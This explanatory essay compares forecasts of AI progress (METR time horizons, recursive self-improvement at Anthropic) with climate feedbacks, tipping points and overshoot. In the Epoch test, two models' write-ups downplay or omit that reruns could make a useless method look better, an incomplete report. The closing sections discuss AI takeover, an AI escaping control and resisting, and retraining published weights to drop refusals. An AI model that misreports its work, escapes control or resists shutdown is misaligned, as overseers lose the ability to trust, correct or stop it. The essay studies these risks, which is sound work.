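On 14 January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted how long the time horizon would be by the end of the year. The best model METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by December. Because progress might recently have sped up, Cotra chose a higher median of 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the time horizon would be below about 40 hours.

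Cotra withdrew the forecast seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR was running out of tasks that the model could not do. Cotra found the results on individual tasks more informative. Of 19 software tasks thought to take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

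Much of the gap between 24 and 100 hours comes from which period's trend is extended. Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025, thirteen months before the forecast date. Starting from its five-hour time horizon, METR's seven-month doubling time gives about 18 hours, its rate since 2023 gives about 40, and its rate since 2024 gives about 110.

By November, the best models could do tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the revised figure from March. The November result isn't on quite the same scale as the forecasts, because METR's tasks are new and most of their human times are estimates. OpenAI has also released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Even so, the March figure may well prove too high.

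Some earlier arguments overestimated the speed of AI progress. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) recalls fairly strong arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, enough to bring time horizons to eight hours by that August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. By this measure, progress in 2025 was about 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump. At the growth rates of that time, going from two hours to eight would take about nine months. AI passed eight hours in February 2026.

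AI progress now multiplies the time horizon by about three in six months, so missing a date by half a year matters more than it does in most fields, where it would count as an excellent forecast.

Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will remain a meaningful measure. Almost nobody could split a one-hour debugging job among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project divides more easily, and one that takes years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. Agents that reliably do two-week tasks might therefore be able to work together on projects of almost any size, and their time horizon would no longer limit them. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that no worker needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

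### Unequal hours

Warming a given volume of water by one degree takes the same amount of heat whether it starts at 10 °C or 20 °C. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale like this. Test scores and time horizons are related to capability, but nobody knows whether equal steps on them represent equal gains in ability. Lewis thinks that without such a scale, neither the claim that AI is "improving exponentially" nor the claim that it has hit a wall has a clear meaning.

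Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, found a clear example of the problem when they re-analysed METR's own data on 26 AI models and the 228 tasks. METR's curve assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a person makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range, but it was almost flat for tasks that take a person between two and 30 minutes.

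A model whose horizon grew from three minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases look the same on the chart. The new curve also predicted results better on tasks that the statisticians had held back to test it.

This does little to undermine the trend. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth, and the flat region mainly affects the models of 2023 and 2024. They are warning about the future, because METR's older tasks go up to about 30 hours and there is no particular reason to expect longer ones to follow the same line. Another flat stretch would make horizons jump without much gain in ability, and a steep one would make progress appear to stall.

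The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. In the January set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. By May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. METR (2026) had also found in March that a mistake in its curve-fitting had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to a quarter, with less effect on older ones.

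### Nine minutes at Google

The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks METR's chart is misleading about real work as well as hard to extend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compared estimates based on the chart with data from inside two AI companies. The data came from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how coding agents perform in the company's own research, and from Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon.

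Naam used the 80% horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds four times in five. For the same models, the METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap was larger for the best model available on 1 September. METR's trend implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about nine minutes.

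These ratios probably overstate the problem. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, which combines many tests; METR had not measured it. The 80% horizon is also the less reliable of METR's two numbers. METR (2026) acknowledges that its curve has too few parameters to fit the 80% point separately, so better results on hard tasks can even lower the 80% horizon.

At a 50% success rate, the gap is smaller but still large. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours for this kind of work, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Results also varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software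 that runs a finished model.

How much this matters depends on whether the gap is stable. If horizons in real work also double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is five doublings, so they would lag the chart by about a year and a half. Naam's more important claim is that real horizons are growing much more slowly. At OpenAI, the 80% horizon rose far less between June and October than METR's trend would imply. If that continued, the chart would become a worse guide to real work every month. But this is only four months of data from one company, and its employees may also have begun giving agents harder jobs as the agents improved.

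### Work without an answer key

METR has tried to measure part of what its older tasks left out. For the November update, it asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged the designs as they would a colleague's proposal. They found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

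Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". METR can't yet say how fast models are improving at tasks of this kind, because it has only a few of them and a change between two verbal grades doesn't give a doubling time.

The difference probably comes from how developers train their models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can grade thousands of attempts quickly, as it can by running code or checking a proof. Nobody can grade a choice of research topic that quickly, because the result may take years to appear. Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it looked for acceleration in several measures of AI progress. The three measures that showed acceleration were mostly about programming and mathematics, and Epoch cautioned that progress may not have sped up in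 the same way on work whose results are harder to check.

The trend is thus a fair guide to one kind of work but of little use for predicting another. The second kind includes much of what people most want to forecast, such as whether AI can take over directing AI research.

### Why AI has trends and no conservation law

Projections of warming rest on the conservation of energy. The heat that the planet gains must equal what comes in minus what goes out, which climate scientists write as

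*N* = *F* − *λ* × Δ*T*

*N* is the heat being absorbed, *F* is the forcing, Δ*T* is the warming so far, and *λ* is the extra heat the planet loses for each degree of warming. Modellers disagree about *λ* because it depends on clouds. But every model has to conserve energy, which limits how wrong even a bad one can be.

Conservation of energy also helps scientists explain surprises. The unexpected heat of 2023 had to come from somewhere, so Goessling and colleagues searched satellite measurements of incoming and outgoing energy and found that the planet was reflecting less sunlight. When Opus 4.6 more than doubled the time horizon in two and a half months, nobody had an equivalent quantity they could trace to find the cause.

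Researchers have proposed a mechanism for the AI trend, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) sets out a simple version. Suppose a task consists of *n* steps, and an agent has a small chance *ε* of getting each one wrong. If a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of success is (1 − *ε*) to the power *n*, which falls to 50% when *n* is about 0.69/*ε*. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the time horizon. For example, an agent that errs on 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one that errs on 0.5% has the same chance with about 138 steps.

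Error rates tend to fall by a fixed proportion each time developers multiply the computing power used in training by a given factor. If computing power grows exponentially, the error rate shrinks exponentially and the horizon grows exponentially, which accounts for the shape of the chart. The trend might also end for this reason, because horizons would grow more slowly if spending on chips slowed.

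But the mechanism is much looser than a law of physics, and some of METR's data are evidence against it. If agents failed through random slips, six attempts at a task with a 50% chance of success would all have the same outcome only about 3% of the time. On tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the agent always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set, where 83% of the groups of repeated attempts had a single outcome. Agents seem to fail mostly because a task needs something they can't do, and the mechanism doesn't predict when they will learn to do it.

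AI also lacks a stable counterpart to *k*, the constant that links emissions to warming. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the effective computing behind the largest models grows roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase in computing corresponds to a time horizon 3.3 times as long under the seven-month trend and ten times as long under the 3.6-month trend. Either computing grew faster than they estimated, or its effect on the horizon changed within a few years, perhaps because developers found better ways to train agents. Forecasters can't know in advance what the next such discovery will be.

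Climate forecasters face a similar unknown because they can't predict how much people will emit, so they publish a separate projection for each level of emissions. This later let Hausfather and colleagues separate errors in the physics from errors in the assumed emissions. Hansen's 1988 projection would have been close if he had known the emissions of the next thirty years. Cotra, by contrast, could have known in January exactly how many chips AI companies would use in 2026 and still not have known whether to expect 20 hours or 100.

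## Self-reinforcing change in the climate and in AI research

AI progress may be hard to forecast partly because AI now does some of the research that improves it. A process that builds on its own results can speed up without additional outside influence. The climate has similar feedback loops, and their effect can be calculated with a short formula.

Suppose that something warms the planet by 1 °C, and that the side effects of this warming add another 0.5 °C. The extra half-degree then adds 0.25 °C, the next round adds 0.125 °C, and so on. The rounds shrink quickly, and together they come to 2 °C. The feedback gain is the share of a change that a loop returns as further change, in this case 0.5. Adding up all the rounds gives

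total response = direct response / (1 − gain)

A gain of 0.5 doubles the direct response, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At a gain of 1, each round of feedback is as large as the one before, so the total grows without limit and the change sustains itself. Small differences in the gain matter more as it approaches 1. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total by 11%, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total.

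### Why the climate as a whole does not run away

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C if nothing else changed. The IPCC's best estimate of the eventual warming is 3 °C, which implies a feedback gain of about 0.6.

Water vapour, a greenhouse gas, is the largest amplifier. Air can hold about 7% more of it for each degree of warming. Melting snow and sea ice uncover darker land and water, which absorb more sunlight. Clouds probably also amplify warming, but scientists disagree about how much. A gain of 0.52 gives 2.5 °C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide, the bottom of the IPCC's likely range. The 4.5 °C that Hansen and colleagues argue for needs a gain of 0.73.

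The gain stays below 1 because a warmer planet radiates more heat. Without feedbacks, the planet would radiate about 3.2 more watts per square metre into space for each degree of warming. The amplifying feedbacks cancel roughly 2 of those watts, so the planet still loses more heat with each degree, and the warming eventually stops.

A single part of the climate can still run away. Greenland's ice sheet rises more than three kilometres above sea level, where the air is cold. If melting lowers the surface, the ice meets warmer air and melts faster, which lowers it further. Once the gain of that loop reaches 1, the ice can keep shrinking after the global temperature has stopped rising. The extra heat that a warmer planet radiates to space can't prevent this, because the loop depends on the height of the ice. The shrinking stops when the ice is gone or is small enough for the climate to support.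 Climate scientists call parts of the climate that can shift in this way tipping elements.

### Better models, more research, better models

In the proposed AI loop, better models do more research, which produces better models. When the loop needs no people, it is often called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Companies have not reached that point. According to the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, AI agents write code, repair research systems and run experiments, but people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. People's share of the work is shrinking, however. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in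 August. The paper's co-authors include Hinton, Bengio and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Discoveries usually get harder as a field matures, which works against the loop. Economists describe the balance with a number *r*, the returns to research effort. This is roughly how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling takes exactly twice as much work, they finish it in the same time as the last one, so progress continues at a constant pace and *r* is 1. If it takes more than twice the work, *r* is below 1 and progress slows down. If it takes less, *r* is above 1 and progress accelerates.

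For example, suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, which makes *r* about 1.7. The doublings then take 6 months, 4.5 months, 3.4 months and so on. Each is three-quarters as long as the one before, so an endless series would fit into 24 months. Some limit would stop a real process first, but perhaps only after very many doublings.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They acknowledge that the estimates rest on limited data and simplified models.

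While people still do part of the research, the gain also depends on how much a better model adds to their output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much it must add for the loop to sustain itself. The paper assumes that research effort and software efficiency have both tripled each year, so *r* is 1. Making training 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Each extra point would therefore have to make research at least 15% more productive, because 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1.

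Anthropic's engineers reported in the spring that AI made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point since February 2025. That puts the gain at roughly 0.6, which happens to be close to the climate's. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the effect, but that the gain has been rising. The planet's radiation keeps the climate's gain below 1, but no law of physics limits the gain in AI research this way.

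### Queues for the same chips

Limited computing power might keep the gain down. Researchers test their ideas by running experiments, and a thousand extra AI researchers would achieve little if they all had to wait for the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading developers from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far research labour can replace computing power. The estimate depends on whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models. Chan and colleagues conclude that if they must, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause a runaway.

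It is unclear whether AI researchers must run their experiments on huge models. A small experiment may reveal little about what works in a huge model, but developers already predict some large-scale results from much smaller models, and better prediction methods may be possible. Training time is another obstacle to faster progress, since a run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are.

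Cunningham and colleagues also describe a runaway in one part of AI research that resembles the ice sheet's. If the low-level code that runs on the chips were 50% efficient, AI might improve it very quickly but could at most double its efficiency. Progress would speed up briefly and then stall unless AI also began to speed up the rest of the research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied how strong the loop already is at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from mid-August to late October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

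METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as they did in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, so it applies to well-specified tasks. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

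The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Different ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

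Outsiders can't check the most important part of the case that AI progress is self-reinforcing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR reported no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but the redactions cover its analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They also cover its reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. The public test scores are therefore much better evidence that progress has accelerated than of what comes next.

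The assessment also shows how hard it is to apply the capability triggers that Bengio and colleagues propose. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In documents for investors, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

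### Sooner is not the same as runaway

Some readers took METR's findings to mean that AI would soon be able to do all AI research, and others that progress would run away once it could. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats these as separate conclusions. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought and a co-author of the paper by Chan and colleagues, now expects full automation considerably earlier than before, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He has become only moderately more confident in a runaway. His reasoning divides the loop into three stages:

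| Stage of the loop | What the recent speed-up suggests | Davidson's new view |
|---|---|---|
| Better models add research labour | A moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour | Much stronger than he thought |
| More labour adds total research effort | Progress doubled before computing power stopped it | Stronger, but computing power may still become the limit |
| More effort produces better models | Some progress simply became easier, for example through reinforcement learning | A little stronger |

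The gain is the product of all three stages, so one weak stage can hold back the whole loop. Davidson thinks the doubling refutes some economists' claim that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. The doubling is still consistent with the milder view that a shortage of chips will begin to slow progress later.

A calculation by Cotra suggests that the need for experiments already limits how much AI progress gains from faster labour. AI progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better software, so doubling overall progress requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. After allowing for discoveries getting harder, Cotra arrives at about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report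 a speed-up of about twelve times.

Cotra concludes that if each improvement in AI speeds up its researchers further, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same figures imply that a tenfold increase in research labour has only doubled progress. Whether another tenfold increase would have as large an effect depends largely on computing power, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

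### A training method that two models did not find

Epoch AI tested whether a model could carry out a whole research project alone (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). Epoch gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. It then compared the models' results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen that method or had access to the internet.

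GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments, so a useless method could look better by chance. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's left it out. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data also failed to match it, so finding the right idea was not the only difficulty.

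This result is compatible with METR's. AI can double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments for people who choose the direction, long before it can do research without them. Anthropic also uses unreleased models that are more capable than the ones Epoch tested. But the estimates of *r* above 1 apply to a world where AI does nearly all the research, and Epoch's test is good evidence that the public models of mid-2026 were well short of that. The test covers only one task, and Owen and Bye note that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

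### The climate comparison above and below a gain of one

If the gain in AI research passed 1, AI progress would differ from climate change in more than speed. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming, but in a runaway each month of AI research would achieve more than the last. At ten times today's pace, progress that now takes fifty years would take five, the interval between national targets under the Paris Agreement. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence appears, which is very close to the case for capability triggers.

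Even then, AI's effects on the economy might stay slow. Cunningham and colleagues think a runaway is more likely at first in work that a program can check, such as coding and mathematics, than in the broader abilities that most jobs require. Narayanan and Kapoor could then still be right about slow diffusion, even as the danger of cyberattacks grew very quickly.

If the gain stayed below 1, climate would remain a useful comparison, but there would be less time to respond to AI. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without a runaway, and doubts that society could cope with that pace. A capability six years away at the old pace would arrive in two or three years.

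People can interrupt the AI research loop more easily than the climate's. Water vapour increases in warmer air whatever anyone decides, whereas the AI loop continues only if a company uses each new model for research. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies at this step. During a tenfold speed-up, though, a rival that skipped the wait could gain up to 20 weeks of progress, measured at today's pace.

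## When change becomes irreversible and when it becomes visible

A process whose feedback gain has reached 1 continues without any further push, but may do so very slowly. Greenland's ice sheet could lose its ability to recover and look much the same a hundred years later. An outcome's commitment is the moment when it becomes unavoidable, and its realization is the period in which it appears. In the climate, realization can continue for thousands of years after commitment. Some people who worry about AI think AI could also pass a point of commitment before anyone noticed.

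### Tipping points need not be sudden

In *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) say that a tipping point occurs when change in part of the climate system sustains itself beyond a certain level of warming and has substantial effects. Their definition does not require the change to be abrupt, meaning faster than the warming that causes it, or irreversible, although most such changes are irreversible.

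How abrupt or visible a change is doesn't determine whether it is permanent. Arctic summer sea ice has declined faster than earlier IPCC reports projected, but it probably has no tipping point, because it shrinks roughly in proportion to cumulative emissions and the loss would stop if the warming did. Greenland's ice sheet would take at least a thousand years to melt, yet once warming passed a threshold, the melting would sustain itself.

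The ice sheet would also be very hard to restore. Ice can fully cover Greenland only when the planet is less than about 0.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation, but an existing ice sheet can survive at higher temperatures because of its height. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. *Status of Earth system tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which Greenland loses enough ice to raise the sea by more than 0.4 metres. In that model, the ice sheet would need tens of thousands of years with less greenhouse gas in the air than before industrialisation to regrow fully.

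### Thresholds and timescales of five tipping elements

The 2022 study estimated thresholds for 16 tipping elements from past climates, observations and models. The 2025 work, a chapter of the Global Tipping Points Report, revised several of them. These are the estimates for five of the best-known elements, with ranges in brackets:

| Tipping element | Threshold, 2022 estimate | 2025 revision | Years the shift takes |
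|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8–3.0) | Range now 0.8–3.4 °C | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C (1.0–3.0) | Even 1.0 °C may not be safe | 2,000 (500–13,000) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0 °C (1.4–8.0) | Collapse possible at today's warming; likelihood unknown | 50 (15–300) |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C (2.0–6.0) | Lower end now 1.5 °C | 100 (50–200) |
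| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5 °C (1.0–2.0) | 1.2 °C (1.0–1.5) | About 10 |

Human-caused warming of 1.37 °C is already above the central estimate of the tipping point for coral reefs and within the ranges for both ice sheets. PIK's *New UN brief highlights governance challenge of Earth system tipping points* (2026) slightly overstates the case for reefs when it says that warming has probably exceeded their whole range, which extends to 1.5 °C.

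Reefs die quickly, so the damage is visible almost as soon as it becomes unavoidable. Heat bleaches corals by making them expel the algae that live inside them. If the next heatwave comes before they recover, many die, and other algae can then cover the reef and keep new coral from growing. Between 2023 and April 2025, about 84% of the world's corals experienced enough heat to cause bleaching. Laboratory tests suggest some species could adapt to the warming the Paris Agreement allows, but nobody has confirmed this in the sea.

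The Amazon's threshold depends on deforestation as well as temperature. The forest recycles about a third of the basin's rain, so clearing one part dries out others. Modelling cited in the 2025 chapter puts large-scale dieback at 3.7 to 4.0 °C of warming if clearing stops, but at only 1.5 to 1.9 °C if clearing reaches 22 to 28% of the forest. People have cleared about 17% since the 1970s. The region's countries can therefore keep the threshold higher by protecting the forest, even if they can't control the world's emissions.

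Scientists know least about the threshold of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), the currents that carry warm, salty water north. Near Greenland the water cools, becomes denser and sinks, which draws more salty water after it. Rain and meltwater dilute the salt, so less water sinks and less salt arrives. A collapse could cool the region around the North Atlantic by 4 to 10 °C. Some studies find that the AMOC has weakened by about 15% over the past 50 years, but another finds no weakening over the past 60. Climate models have recently produced an abrupt weakening without using an extreme emissions scenario or artificially adding fresh water. But other modelling suggests that winds over the Southern Ocean would keep a weaker circulation going even under extreme warming. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* puts the likely threshold at around 2 °C, which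 sounds more certain than this evidence allows.

The thresholds also affect one another. Meltwater from Greenland can weaken the AMOC, for example. In 2025 Armstrong McKay and colleagues assessed 20 such links and found that most make other tipping elements less stable. A few may have the opposite effect, and an AMOC collapse might stabilise the southern Amazon.

### Thirty kilometres at Thwaites

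The Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica shows that a change can become irreversible long before it has fully happened. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock below sea level, and in places the rock slopes downwards inland. The grounding line is where the ice lifts off the rock and begins to float. When the grounding line retreats down such a slope, it reaches thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster, so the line retreats further. The retreat can stop only where the rock rises again.

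When Armstrong McKay and colleagues wrote in 2022, the grounding line at Thwaites Glacier was about 30 kilometres from a ridge under the ice and was retreating by about a kilometre a year. At that pace it would reach the ridge in about 30 years. The loss of Thwaites could destabilise much of West Antarctica, but a full collapse would take at least 500 years and probably about 2,000.

The collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet would raise the sea by three to five metres. A rise of four metres over 2,000 years would average 2 millimetres a year, about half of today's rise from all causes. People on the coast might see nothing unusual for generations after the collapse had become unavoidable. The collapse could also happen much faster, since West Antarctica added up to 4.4 metres to sea level by 2300 across 16 ice-sheet models under high emissions.

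Scientists can't yet tell whether West Antarctica's ice is already committed to retreat. One modelling study suggests that part of the coast near Thwaites may have passed a tipping point, and another finds that it has not. The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* concludes that governments that wait for certainty will act too late. This is reasonable for West Antarctica, because scientists may not be able to settle the question until they see the retreat itself.

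### What continues after emissions stop

If people stopped emitting carbon dioxide, the global temperature would stay roughly where it was. As the deep ocean slowly warmed, it would take up less heat, which would let the surface warm further. But the ocean and plants would also keep slowly removing carbon dioxide from the air, which would cool the planet. The IPCC's 2021 assessment projects that these effects would nearly cancel, changing the temperature by less than 0.3 °C in either direction over the following decades.

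Future emissions largely determine how much more the planet warms. People often say that decades of further warming are already "in the pipeline", which would be true if the concentration of carbon dioxide stayed at its present level, but keeping it there would require continued emissions.

Sea level responds differently because it depends on how long the planet stays warm. Water expands as it warms, and heat takes centuries to reach the deep ocean. Ice sheets also keep shrinking until they either reach a size the new climate can sustain or disappear. According to the IPCC, the sea will rise by about 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stops at 1.5 °C, and by 2 to 6 metres if it stops at 2 °C.

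Some of this rise is probably unavoidable. Greenland's ice may add about 30 centimetres whatever people emit from now on, and projections show Antarctica losing ice faster even if the temperature stays at today's level. A government that reaches zero emissions can expect to stop contributing to further warming within its voters' lifetimes, but it will have to keep raising its sea walls long after that.

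### How long a threshold can be exceeded

Passing a threshold does not immediately commit a system to tip (Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox, 2024). Above the threshold, the system has no stable state nearby and drifts towards a different one, but slowly at first, so it returns to its old state if the temperature falls back soon enough. *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this using simple models in which warming peaks and then settles at 1.5 °C.

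A mathematical result from 2019 describes the trade-off between the size and the duration of an overshoot. Near a typical threshold, a simplified model of the system is

*τ* × d*x*/d*t* = *x*² + *r*

Here *x* shows how far the system has moved towards its new state, *τ* is the timescale on which it responds, and *r* measures how far the warming is above the threshold. If *r* is negative, *x* can settle at a stable value. If *r* is positive, no such value exists and *x* keeps growing. Suppose that *r* rises to a peak *R* and falls again in a smooth arc, spending *T* years above zero. The system recovers if

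*R* × *T*² < 4*τ*²

The highest survivable peak is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the overshoot's duration, so an overshoot that lasts half as long can be four times as high. Slower systems are also safer under this formula, because a system that responds ten times more slowly than an otherwise identical one can survive the same peak for ten times as long.

A hypothetical ice sheet and ocean current have the same temperature threshold. The ice sheet can just survive a peak of 0.5 °C above that threshold for 100 years. The current responds 40 times faster, which is the ratio between the central timescales of West Antarctica and the AMOC.

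| Peak above the threshold | Longest survivable overshoot, ice sheet | Longest survivable overshoot, ocean current |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 100 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 °C | 71 years | 1.8 years |
| 2 °C | 50 years | 1.3 years |

These figures illustrate the rule and are not forecasts for any real ice sheet or current. The formula is most accurate for small overshoots. But the contrast explains why Global Tipping Points advises limiting peak warming to protect fast systems and limiting the length of the overshoot to protect slow ones.

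The temperature also has to come back down, which would be very hard. Every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 0.45 °C, so cooling it by half a degree would mean removing about 1,100 billion tonnes from the air, equal to 26 years of emissions at today's rate. In 2025 Armstrong McKay and colleagues described removal on the scale that Greenland might need as hypothetical. And if Greenland's threshold is 0.8 °C, a return to 1.5 °C won't save the ice sheet.

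Peter Cox, who worked on the 2021 study, found it encouraging, saying in Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) that "there is always value in trying to slow and reverse climate change". Another scientist, Steven Lade, feared that people would misread the result as permission to do nothing for a century. That would be a misreading because the time allowed by the formula includes the years needed to bring the temperature down. If people wait until an overshoot has lasted 90 of its 100 safe years, they have ten years to remove the excess warming.

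### What people mean by a point of no return in AI

In AI debates, the term closest to commitment is the point of no return. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, defines it as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He was advising people who were planning their careers. If AI takes political control in fifteen years, but nobody can change the outcome after the first five, a research career that produces results only after ten years would be too late, even though the takeover would still be five years away.

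Kokotajlo gives three examples, none of which requires an AI system to have seized power yet. In one, a developer has a superhuman AI agent that is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it and competitors will soon release their own. In another, much weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition makes it impossible to slow down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has divided people so deeply that governments can no longer take the risk seriously.

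The idea comes partly from climate change. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who named climate as a case in which the effects come long after the point of no return. Ord advised focusing on the time when people can still act rather than on when the disaster happens.

A weakness of the definition is that it depends on who "we" are, whereas an ice sheet's threshold is the same no matter who is trying to save it. A small group of researchers might lose all influence over AI companies while the American and Chinese governments could still shut down their data centres. Influence can also fade over many years, as Kokotajlo acknowledges, in which case any single date is only approximate.

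Three developments in AI are often described as irreversible. They differ in what commits people to the outcome and in how much they could still undo:

| Development | What makes the outcome unavoidable | What appears later | Length of the gap | What people could still undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes a model's weights | Outsiders make copies | Misuse of the copies | Days to years | Some of the harm, but not the release |
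| People gradually lose influence | They depend on AI and lack the power to change that | Institutions that no longer serve people | Years to decades | Early steps, at a rising cost |
| An AI system suddenly escapes control | Nobody can contain or shut down the system | Open resistance or large-scale damage | Hours to years; unknown | Perhaps nothing |

### Copies that nobody can recall

Publishing weights is the clearest case of an irreversible change in AI because it has happened many times. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum, and people around the world downloaded them. Meta could not recall those copies, though it could change its rules for later models.

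A brief release can be as permanent as a long one. If a developer publishes a dangerous model by mistake and deletes the file the next day, the overshoot is safe only if nobody copied the file while it was online. One outsider with a copy can share it again, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

The harm from a published model may come much later than its release. An attacker might need months to find a use for the model, and new software tools might make it more capable than it was when the developer tested it. During that time, people can repair vulnerable software and improve their defences. Cloud companies can also refuse to run the model, which matters if it is too large for ordinary computers. The model becomes less of a threat once defenders have much better ones.

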